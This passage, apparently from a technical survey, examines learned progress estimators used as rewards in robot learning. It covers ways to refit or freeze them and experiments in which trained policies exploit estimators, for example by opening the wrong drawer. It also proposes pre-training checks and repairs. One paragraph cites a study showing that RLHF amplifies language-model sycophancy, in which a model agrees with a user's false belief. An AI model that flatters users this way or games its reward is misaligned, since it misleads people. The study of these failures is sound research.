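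Selecting states by their scores turns an estimator's random errors into a bias. Suppose a policy can reach ten unfamiliar states, all with a true progress of 0.50, and the estimator's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.65. With 100 such states, it will be about 0.75. A policy that maximizes the score therefore selects the state whose progress is most overestimated, and the overestimate tends to grow as the policy explores more states.

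Engineers can respond in three ways. One is to keep the estimator *frozen*, so it doesn't change while the policy trains. The reward then means the same thing throughout training, and nobody has to label new data. This works best if the estimator has already learned from varied behavior. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) notes that ReWiND and Robometer take this approach and use large robot datasets and pretrained models to cover more states in advance.

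Researchers can also *refit* the estimator by training it further on the policy's own rollouts, which gives it examples of the policy's mistakes. Or they can keep it frozen but ignore scores that seem uncertain. That needs no new labels, but the estimator never learns how to score unfamiliar states.

### Refitting alongside the policy

Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, alternated between training the policy and refitting the estimator. For step t of a demonstration with T steps, the estimator's target is δ^(T−t), with δ set to 0.95. The target is 1 at the goal, 0.60 ten steps earlier and 0.36 twenty steps earlier. For every state in the policy's rollouts, the target is 0. Training minimizes the sum of two average squared errors:

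E_demo[(f(s_t) − δ^(T−t))²] + E_rollout[f(s_t)²],

where f is the estimator's score. The policy's reward is the progress difference minus a small penalty for uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained five copies of the estimator and calculated the standard deviation of their scores.

A target of 0 for rollout states requires no labeling, but it is wrong for any useful step, especially in a rollout that succeeds. If a state is equally common in demonstrations and rollouts, the score that minimizes the error is half the demonstration target. If it is four times as common in rollouts, that score is a fifth of the target. Repeated visits by the policy therefore lower an overrated state's score, which is the purpose of the method, but they also lower the goal's score when the policy keeps reaching the goal. Lee, Szot and colleagues suggest stopping early and lowering the learning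 rate to limit this effect.

They tested the method on a simulated arm that picks up a block and moves it to a target, with more varied starting positions than in the demonstrations. The policy succeeded about 75% of the time, but it failed to learn the task when they trained the estimator on demonstrations and then froze it. They report similar results on their other tasks.

The uncertainty penalty mattered much less. The average success rate was 68.7% higher with the penalty and 66.7% higher without it, compared with an older method that only learns to distinguish expert states from the policy's states.

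Ayalew and colleagues use a milder correction called *push-back*. If the estimator scores a rollout state at 0.60, the new target is 0.9 × 0.60, or 0.54. Repeated updates lower the score further, while continued training on demonstrations maintains the scores of states that resemble expert behavior.

They compared versions with and without push-back on six simulated Meta-World tasks, with five training runs each. Push-back helped most on opening a door and hammering. On a simple reaching task, the policy trained with push-back did well after a tenth of the training but then declined more than it did with the frozen estimator. The researchers suspect that push-back kept lowering the scores of a policy that already behaved much like the expert. The frozen version outperformed all the competing methods on reaching and on opening a drawer. *ProgAgent* (2026) still uses push-back, to try to counter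 falsely high scores for states that look familiar but that the agent hasn't explored.

These two experiments isolate the effect of refitting the estimator, since the rest of each method stayed the same. Both were run in simulation, though, and the frozen estimators had been trained only on successful demonstrations. The experiments show that lowering scores on a policy's own states can prevent failures. But the refitting targets were set low by design rather than measured from progress, so the results don't show that the estimator learned to judge those states accurately.

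Low targets can also discourage useful new behavior. In a study by Li and colleagues, people controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moves only some axes at a time. The robot can take a shorter path by moving all its joints together, but a method that sets the target for every new state to 0 does not reward it for doing so.

The method looks for states in a rollout where the estimator is confident. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the scores vary. The estimator counts as confident about a state if the scores vary less than those of the most uncertain demonstration state. States between two confident ones get interpolated targets, and other states still get 0. For example, if one confident state is 40 steps from the goal and the next is 10 steps from it, the state halfway between them gets the target for 25 steps, which is 0.28 if δ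 is 0.95.

On a real pick-and-place task, this method took 12 seconds, compared with 100 for plain imitation. But the interpolated targets depend on the estimator's own scores, so a confident mistake at either end also distorts the targets in between.

### SPIRAL: one set of labels, then three rounds

Chen and colleagues, who built SARM2, use human labels instead. Their training loop, SPIRAL, refits the estimator once and then freezes it. For folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard, it works as follows:

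1. A general robot policy learns to imitate demonstrations of the task. There were 20 hours of demonstrations for shorts and 10 for the whiteboard.
2. The original SARM2 scores the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning on these scores produces a better policy without any new robot attempts.
3. Meanwhile, people label about 100 rollouts of the first policy, the one that only imitates. They divide each rollout into segments, mark each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake, and give the rollout a final progress value. This takes two to three hours.
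4. SARM2 trains further on these rollouts, mixed with half of its original training data so that it doesn't fit the small new set too closely. This takes about a tenth of the computing needed for the original training.
5. The better policy makes 50 to 100 new rollouts, the refitted SARM2 scores them, and the policy trains on the scores. The experiments repeat this step for three rounds, with no further progress labels. A person only resets the scene and watches for danger.

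SPIRAL labels the weakest policy's rollouts because they contain the most varied mistakes. Later policies may make different mistakes, but SPIRAL limits how far they can drift. It keeps the original robot policy unchanged and trains a small network to correct its actions, penalizing large corrections.

The table shows the results after three rounds. All three versions of the loop started from the policy in the second row and differed in the reward they used. Robometer had the same further training as SARM2, including the labeled rollouts.

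| Training | Flat shorts (of 12) | Crumpled shorts (of 12) | Whiteboard (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SARM2 scores on demonstrations (starting point) | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Three rounds, success reward only | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Three rounds, refitted Robometer | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Three rounds, refitted SARM2 | 12 | 8 | 18 |

When the policy was rewarded only for success, it went from folding crumpled shorts in 4 of 12 trials to 2 of 12. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the loop reinforcing flawed attempts, because a single reward at the end can't identify which actions were useful in about three minutes of flattening. This is plausible, but the drop is too small to confirm it. If two equally good policies had six successes between them in 12 trials each, their counts would differ by at least two about 64% of the time.

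SARM2's 8-to-5 lead over Robometer on crumpled shorts could also be chance, since a gap that large would occur about 41% of the time if the two methods were equally good. By the same measure, a gap as large as its 8-to-2 lead over the success reward would occur only about 4% of the time. SARM2 also came first on all three tests, which makes a real advantage more likely.

Chen and colleagues also report that the refitted estimator can't reliably detect whether very crumpled shorts have become flatter after each attempt, so the reward stays roughly constant or becomes noisy when the robot most needs guidance.

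None of these results shows how much the refitting helped. The appendix tests the design of the estimator and the way the policy learns from its rewards, but includes no run of the loop with the original SARM2. Robometer had the same labels, so its lower scores don't isolate the effect of refitting either. A direct test would start from the same policy, run three rounds with SARM2 as it was before the labeling, and compare the results with those from the refitted version.

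A related experiment tested a different kind of adaptation. Robo-Dopamine usually adapts its estimator to one demonstration of the new task. When Tan and colleagues skipped this step, average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, because the estimator sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalized good ones. Adapting the estimator to an unfamiliar task helped, but the demonstration contained none of the policy's own mistakes.

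### Freezing the estimator but doubting it

Robo-Dopamine's optional consistency check relies on its two direct comparisons, a forward one with the start and a backward one with the goal. Tan and colleagues observe that the two tend to agree in familiar states and diverge in unfamiliar ones. If F is the forward estimate, B the backward estimate and M their average, the relative disagreement and the resulting weight are

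D = |B − F| / (M + ε)

w = exp(−αD²),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and α controls how strictly the system treats disagreement. The new progress score is

p′ = p + (w/2) × (M − p + h),

where p is the previous score and h is the change predicted from the latest pair of images.

Suppose the previous score is 0.50 and h is 0.04. If both direct estimates are 0.56, w is 1 and the score rises to 0.55. If instead the forward estimate is 0.90 and the backward one is 0.50, M is 0.70. With α at 5, w is about 0.20, and the score rises to 0.52 instead of the 0.62 it would reach without the weight.

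The check can't catch an error that both estimates share, and they may well share errors because they come from the same model. It is also weaker near the end of a task, because the formula divides the disagreement by the average score. With α at 5, a gap of 0.10 between the estimates gives a weight of 0.29 when their average is 0.20, but 0.94 when it is 0.90. Tan and colleagues chose this because they consider accurate guidance most important early on. But Robo-Dopamine declares success when its score reaches 0.95, so a false score near the end can do the most damage. The main ablations test averaging several estimates but not this check, so the check's contribution is unclear.

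*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a progress reward only when its estimator is confident. The estimator compares five-frame clips and was trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data. For a new task, it needs one successful demonstration, in which each clip has a progress value based on when it occurs. During practice, the system finds the demonstration clip that best matches the robot's latest frames and, if the match is good enough, uses that clip's progress value.

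How good is good enough depends on the clip, because distinctive movements attract higher similarity scores than uneventful ones. The system therefore compares the demonstration with itself first. If g is the similarity score and r_j is clip j, the threshold is

δ_j = max_k g(r_j, r_k) − 0.5.

For example, if the best score for a clip within the demonstration is 3.0, a robot clip has to score at least 2.5 to count as a match. The robot earns a reward of 1 when a confident match gives it a higher progress value than any before, and 0 otherwise. It can't earn more reward by undoing and repeating its work, but it also loses nothing for dropping an object.

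On two simulated tasks, policies did worse with no confidence gate or with a very strict one, which rejected so many matches that the reward became almost as sparse as one given only for success. In a single example, Yang and colleagues also compared the total rewards for a successful and a failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with the gate, and about 1.9 times as much without it. For four other estimators, scored by the same rule but without a gate, the ratio of failed to successful reward was between 0.82 and 0.97.

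On real robots, the researchers compared policies after 90 practice attempts. Every figure is out of 30 trials.

| Task | Before practice | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing an object from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The results show that a frozen estimator can work well on real robots without task-specific training. They don't show how much of the advantage comes from the gate, because no real-robot test removed it. RARM also differed in its training, its reward rule, and its use of a successful demonstration for comparison.

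A confidence gate has the same weakness as a target of 0 for new states, because the robot gets no progress reward for a good solution that looks unlike the demonstration. RARM tolerates some deviation. In simulation, moving the robot's arm 5 cm off course during an attempt lowered the success rate from 95.6% to 90.9%, and moving it 20 cm lowered the rate to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that handling entirely different strategies remains an open problem.

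### What refitting costs

Refitting the estimator changes the reward while the policy is learning from it. Suppose a robot raises its score from 0 to 0.8 and receives a reward of 0.8. The refitted estimator then scores the same state at 0.6. If the robot undoes all its work, it loses only 0.6, so it has gained 0.2 for ending up where it started. Recalculating old rewards with the new estimator fixes this error, but the policy and its value function have already learned from the old rewards and need time to adjust.

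New labels can also change what the score means. Before SPIRAL's practice rounds, the whiteboard policy sometimes held the board by the lower bar of its stand, which made it wobble. The board still got cleaner, but Chen and colleagues labeled these segments as adjustments with zero reward because they wanted a steadier grip. The policy stopped using the unstable grip. The correction was useful, but the refitted score now reflected a preference about how to do the task as well as how much of it was done.

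Two to three hours of labeling is modest for one task, but the work must be repeated for each new task, and perhaps whenever a policy develops new kinds of mistakes. Automatic labels avoid this work, but they can reinforce an estimator's errors. For example, an estimator might give a mug on the wrong shelf a score of 0.96 in a system that counts any score above 0.95 as a success. If the system adds that rollout to the training data as a successful example, the final frame's target becomes 1. Refitting then raises the score for the wrong shelf, the policy puts the mug there more often, and the next round contains more false successes.

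Automatic targets that are too low have the opposite effect, making the estimator too pessimistic about the policy's good attempts. An independent judgment of success keeps a failed attempt from entering the training data as a success. For instance, Amin and colleagues retrain the value function in π*0.6 on new attempts, each labeled as a success or failure. SPIRAL avoids the cycle differently. People label the rollouts used for refitting, and the estimator never trains on its own scores afterward.

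## How policies exploit progress estimators

Before trusting a learned reward, engineers usually check that it scores successful attempts above failed ones and that the policy's success rate rises during training. *CriticHack* (Luo et al.) describes cases where both checks passed even as the policies learned to act on the wrong object more often. The estimators were frozen throughout, so a changing reward can't explain the result.

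### Opening the wrong drawer

The main task is the simulated one from the first section, in which a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails the task but pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. These labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, but the estimators receive only eight camera frames and the instruction.

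Luo and colleagues took a policy trained only on demonstrations and trained copies of it further with different rewards, using 5,040 attempts per run. They tested every copy on the same 512 random seeds. In the main runs, the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame, not its progress score. Other runs used RoboReward-8B's rating of the attempt, or Robometer's step-by-step progress predictions with an automatic ending. The control runs used true completion, which is how far the middle drawer was open at the end, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

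| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer, probability of success | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer, progress with automatic ending | 22.9% | 25.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
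| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

When the reward was Robometer's probability of success, success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five simulated runs and in three more on a second machine. RoboReward-8B had a similar effect. When the reward was true completion, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 percentage points, within the margin of error.

The researchers then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition in the table. The policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often as the starting policy. Their wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than that of the policies trained on true completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The difference in success rate between the Robometer and true-completion policies was too small to interpret.

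In the runs with an automatic ending, a false success can reduce the robot's total penalty in two ways. The penalty for each step is 1 minus the predicted progress, so overestimated progress lowers it, and the penalties stop once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment on the same task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The failures also passed it earlier, after 236 steps on average instead of 295, so opening the wrong drawer often spared the robot about 60 steps of penalties.

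Rewarding progress isn't the problem in itself. In three runs from another starting policy, the robot received a reward for each true increase in the middle drawer's opening and a penalty for each decrease. Success rose by 13.3 points, and wrong-object failures didn't increase. When the same starting policy was trained with Robometer's probability of success, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points.

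### Why the estimator looked accurate

On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer had an AUC of 0.850, so a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But in 352 of the failures, the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and Robometer usually gave these a low score. Only the other 72 were wrong-object failures.

The overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for the two kinds of failure, with weights equal to their shares of all 424 failures:

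(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

Robometer thus separated successes from ordinary failures well (AUC 0.914), but was little better than guessing at separating them from wrong-object failures (0.539). The overall AUC was a poor indicator of this weakness, because it would have been 0.93 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure below every success, and still 0.76 if it had ranked every one above every success.

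To find out what Robometer's scores depended on, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup," the average scores fell to about 0.01, so the scores depend on the type of task. With "open the top drawer," attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top one averaged only 0.60. Robometer was rewarding the opening of a drawer, regardless of which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

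The training data may explain this. To train Robometer, Liang and colleagues drew mismatched pairs of videos and instructions from the whole dataset, where most other tasks look obviously different. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which a robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

### Which outcomes become more common

The success rate rose because a reward that doesn't distinguish between the two drawers is still higher for opening one than for opening neither. A short derivation shows how much more often each outcome should occur.

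Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting policy. Outcome c has the starting share p₀(c), the new share p(c) and the reward r(c). The quantity to maximize is

Σ p(c) r(c) − β Σ p(c) log(p(c)/p₀(c)),

where the second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far the new shares are from the old ones, and β is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the total. This requires r(c) − β log(p(c)/p₀(c)) to have the same value for every outcome. Solving for the new share gives

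p(c) ∝ p₀(c) e^{r(c)/β}.

Optimization multiplies each outcome's share by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimization.

The table applies this rule to the starting policy's outcomes and Robometer's average score for each. It is only an illustration, because scores vary within each outcome and the β of 0.5 is arbitrary.

| Outcome | Starting share | Average score | Multiplier e^{r/β} | New share |
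|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both come to make up a larger share of attempts, while the share of other failures shrinks. Wrong-object failures become more common even though they score lower than successes, because when optimization is weak, an outcome's share rises whenever its average reward is above the average for all attempts, which is 0.32 here.

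*Sycophancy* in language models, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, follows the same rule. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that weak optimization increases this tendency when the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. They warn that comparing averages isn't enough under strong optimization, because a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate.

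The drawer experiments include an example of this. Luo and colleagues scored 20,992 attempts by policies from the second starting point, and 13 of the 16 highest scores went to wrong-object failures. In a more constrained experiment, they froze the policy and let training choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each tending to produce certain movements. In one run with Robometer's reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4, so by then the success rate did reveal the problem.

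The rule also suggests that weak policies are the most likely to exploit the estimator. If a policy succeeded 90% of the time and made each of the two kinds of failure 5% of the time, the same average scores would give an overall average of about 0.62. Wrong-object failures, at 0.61, would be slightly below that average, so they should become rarer under weak optimization.

To test the rule against real training, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's attempts by their individual scores, choosing β to match the rise in reward during training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over all eight Robometer runs. For the second starting policy, the rule was almost exact on wrong-object failures but predicted only half of the increase in success. Some error is unavoidable because reweighting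 can only change how often existing behaviors occur, while training also creates new ones. The learning algorithm also limited the size of each update instead of applying the penalty in the formula.

### A check before training

Because the rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, engineers can test a reward before they train on it:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
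3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

This took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos.

The last step depends on which attempts wrong-object failures compete with. In the drawer task, training can turn any kind of attempt into a wrong-object failure, so the comparison is with all attempts. In the second task, a robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a second cube nearby is either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. In this task, stacking the wrong cube mainly replaces stacking the right one, so the comparison is with successes.

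Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever red cube was there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that the policy would stack the wrong cube more often when the near-red decoy was in that position, but not when the two cubes were swapped. They also predicted no increase if the policy trained with near-red and blue decoys together, because Robometer gave low scores to stacks made with the blue decoy.

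The table lists all nine tests. "Comparison score" is the average score of the competing attempts. The last column shows how often wrong-object failures occurred before and after training. Two of the scores, 0.52 and 0.45, come from the researchers' breakdown by color and position.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
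| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase (made afterward) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer progress with automatic ending | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase (made afterward) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, Robometer with re-rendering | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
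| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, both decoy colors | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, Robometer with re-rendering | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct when compared with runs that used a true reward, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The stacking result is especially convincing because the same estimator and starting policy produced opposite results when the cubes swapped places.

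However, someone has to study the starting policy to choose the right comparison for the check. Comparing wrong-cube stacks with all attempts, as in the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase in two more stacking tests, where the overall averages were 0.34 and 0.30. Nine tests on two tasks also don't show how often the check would work elsewhere, and it can only detect kinds of failure that someone thought to label.

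### Putting the other objects back

When a reward fails the check, optimizing more gently only delays the damage. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Discarding uncertain scores would help only if the estimator's scores for the wrong drawer were uncertain.

Luo and colleagues instead change the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, a program restores the scene at each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original position, and renders the frame again. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name it, the new frames show it closed, so the robot gets no credit for opening it.

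On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, but lowered that of successes only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training with the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-cube stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, and those trained with the original Robometer reward did so in 24.2%.

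Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help, so the benefit came from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved by more than 1 mm, reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of its 88 successes, the starting policy had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

The repair needs no success labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and change the scene, so it can't correct a reward while a robot practices in the real world. It also requires identifying which objects the instruction refers to. That is easy for "open the middle drawer" and harder for "make room on the shelf," where the robot has to move objects the instruction doesn't name. Because the program puts the other objects back, the estimator can't penalize a robot for knocking one over.

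Another repair multiplies Robometer's score by the output of a small success classifier, which the researchers trained on 384 labeled attempts. From the second starting policy, this raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, so adding Robometer's score to it had no measurable benefit.

### False successes elsewhere

In the real-robot comparison by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward rewarded picking up the wrong object, but the drawer experiments show that Robometer can also make this kind of error when the objects are similar enough.

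Estimators can also give too much credit for handling the right object. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt that ended with a toy monkey still in the air above a towel, yet Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it 5 out of 5. It gave only 2 out of 5 to an attempt that successfully opened a drawer.

Such errors matter even more when a policy has no other source of reward. *SOLE-R1* tests this case on 40 simulated and real tasks, with policies that start from random actions and receive no demonstrations or success signals. Policies reached at least 50% success on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the reward model, on five with Gemini, and on 24 with the paper's own model, also called SOLE-R1, which was trained to reason about changes in a video before scoring them.

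To find out why the other policies failed, the researchers compared each one's highest predicted progress with the highest true reward it achieved. With GPT-5 and the Gemini models, most failures had high predicted progress and low true reward, because the policies had learned behavior that looked successful. With SOLE-R1, both values were usually low. Its low scores were correct, since the task wasn't done, but they were too flat or noisy for the policy to improve.

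A manual review of 100 rollouts found the same pattern. Detecting a success that hadn't happened was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures, 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 9% of SOLE-R1's. For example, a model might treat an object as grasped because the gripper was close to it. SOLE-R1's most common error, in 34% of its failures, was missing a brief event such as a first contact.

Including simulated attempts with random errors in SOLE-R1's training data helped prevent exploitation. Policies exploited the estimator much more often when it was trained only on expert videos and reversed clips.

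Part of the exploitation may come from the reward formula. The policies were rewarded at each step for the level of the progress score, so they could also earn reward by waiting at a falsely high score. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of errors in the scores.

Unlike the drawer policies, these policies had a true success rate that stayed near zero, so an engineer who measured it would notice the failure immediately.

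### Low error and bad choices

A policy can still exploit an estimator that has a low average error on recorded attempts. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had several models choose the best of 20 recorded robot attempts. They measured *regret*, the true score of the best attempt minus that of the chosen one, on RoboReward's scale from 1 to 5.

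| Model | Average error | Regret | Recordings where rewording the instruction reversed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Not applicable | 1.40 | Not applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 1.33 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 16% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 11% |

The three general-purpose models have nearly the same average error, but one chooses hardly better than chance, and another has less than half that model's regret. RoboReward-8B has less than half of Claude's average error but slightly more regret. The two measures can rank models differently because average error counts every attempt equally, while regret depends on the few attempts that a model scores highest.

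The last column counts recordings that a model rated as a failure under one wording of the goal and as a success under another. Models with higher counts usually had higher regret. This doesn't prove that sensitivity to wording caused the bad choices, since poor video understanding could worsen both measures.

Choosing among 20 recordings is mild optimization, whereas a policy in training can produce many more attempts like the ones an estimator overrates. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for the general result that a policy optimized on a learned reward can have high regret even when the reward's prediction error is low.

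An estimator can have a low average error and still reward a policy for failing every time. Suppose an estimator learns from 1,000 attempts, of which 500 succeed, 499 fail in ordinary ways and one fails by opening the wrong drawer. It scores every success at 0.95, every ordinary failure at 0 and the wrong-drawer attempt at 1. If the correct scores are 1 for success and 0 for any failure, the average error is only 0.026. But a policy that fully maximizes the estimator's score will always open the wrong drawer.

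### Is a rising success rate good enough?

In simulation, Robometer raised the drawer policies' success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, and most of the attempts that became wrong-object failures would probably have failed anyway. If a failed attempt does no harm, a reward that produces more successes is useful even if it changes how the policies fail.

But some failures are worse than others. Opening the wrong drawer is worse than stopping in front of the cabinet, particularly if the drawers contain medicines. Suppose a success is worth 1, a wrong-object failure is worth −c, and any other failure is worth 0. Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 points and wrong-object failures by 10.9, so it changes the total value of 100 simulated attempts by 10.2 − 10.9c, which is negative if c is more than 0.94. On the real arm, where wrong-object failures increased by more than twice as much as successes,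 the change is negative if c is more than about 0.42.

The robot also didn't get better at choosing a drawer. Among simulated attempts that ended in success or a wrong-object failure, successes made up 55% before training and 52% afterward. With true completion as the reward, the share rose to 66%. On the real arm, it fell from 57% to 42% with Robometer.

Across all eight simulated Robometer runs, half of the additional successes also pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm, which makes the gain in success less impressive. Successes without this side effect rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points for true completion.

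The objection holds for tasks where every failure is harmless, such as practice in a simulator that resets itself. For other tasks, engineers need to count harmful kinds of failure separately, using measurements that don't come from the reward model.

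## Progress scores as weights on demonstrations

Reinforcement learning lets a policy repeat whatever scores well, including behavior that the estimator overrates. A more cautious approach is to keep imitating recorded actions and use the estimator only to decide how much each one counts. Plain imitation minimizes the average of a loss ℓᵢ, which measures the mismatch between the policy's action and recorded action i. Weighted imitation minimizes

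Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where the weight wᵢ is larger for actions that advanced the task. If every weight is either 0 or 1, the method is called filtering, because the policy imitates some recorded actions and ignores the rest.

### Weights from advantages

The idea is older than most progress estimators. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, give each recorded action the weight

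w = exp(A/β),

where A is the action's advantage and β controls how selective the training is. In the shirt example from the first section, a good grip had an advantage of 0.06 and a tug that wrinkled the cloth had −0.09. If β is 0.05, their weights are 3.3 and 0.17, so the grip counts about 20 times as much as the tug.

The exponential comes from the same kind of trade-off as the rule for the drawer outcomes. Peng and colleagues maximize the expected improvement over the policy that produced the data, but they keep the new policy close to that one because their estimate of the improvement is accurate only nearby. They also cap the weights, since a few very large ones can destabilize training.

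They estimate A by subtracting the learned value of the state from the total reward that followed the action. This gives no information if every recording succeeds and the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for success. Every total and every state value is then 1, so every advantage is 0 and all the weights are equal.

A progress score avoids this problem. Over k steps, the advantage is roughly the rewards collected plus V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ). Replacing the value V with the progress score φ and dropping the rewards leaves φ(sₜ₊ₖ) − φ(sₜ), which varies even among successful recordings. But this progress difference isn't a true advantage, because it doesn't compare an action with the usual result from the same state. For example, a gain of 0.01 may be excellent when a shirt is tangled but poor when it is almost folded.

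### Weighting the shirt demonstrations

Chen and colleagues call their version *reward-aligned behavior cloning*. Their policy outputs actions in chunks of 25, which take a little less than a second. SARM scores the recording at the start and end of each chunk, and the weight depends on the difference r:

1. The program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the differences. If the mean is negative, it uses 0 instead.
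2. A linear ramp converts r to a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 at μ − 2σ, 0.5 at μ and 1 at μ + 2σ.
3. If r is negative, the weight is 0 whatever the ramp gives.
4. If r is above a threshold κ, the weight is 1.

Between 0 and κ, the weight is

w = (r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The table shows the weights when μ and σ are both 0.01. The last column uses the threshold from the shirt experiment.

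| Progress difference | Ramp alone | Weight if κ is 0.03 | Weight if κ is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A gain of 0.01 per chunk would complete the task in about a minute and a half, a pace that only the fastest 5% of demonstrations reach. Chunks that beat this pace get full weight. Chunks that make no progress still get a weight of 0.25 in this example, so the method removes chunks that lose progress but only reduces the influence of those that stall.

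The researchers trained four policies from the same general robot policy and gave each one 12 trials per task. The table shows how many shirts each policy folded after 20,000 and 40,000 training steps.

| Demonstrations and weights | Flat, 20,000 steps | Crumpled, 20,000 steps | Flat, 40,000 steps | Crumpled, 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Episodes under two minutes (20 hours), equal weights | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
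| All 200 hours, weights from ReWiND | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| All 200 hours, weights from SARM | 7 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

After 40,000 steps, the policy with SARM weights succeeded on 83% of flat shirts and 67% of crumpled ones, compared with 8% and 0% for plain imitation. With ReWiND weights, the rates were 50% and 25%.

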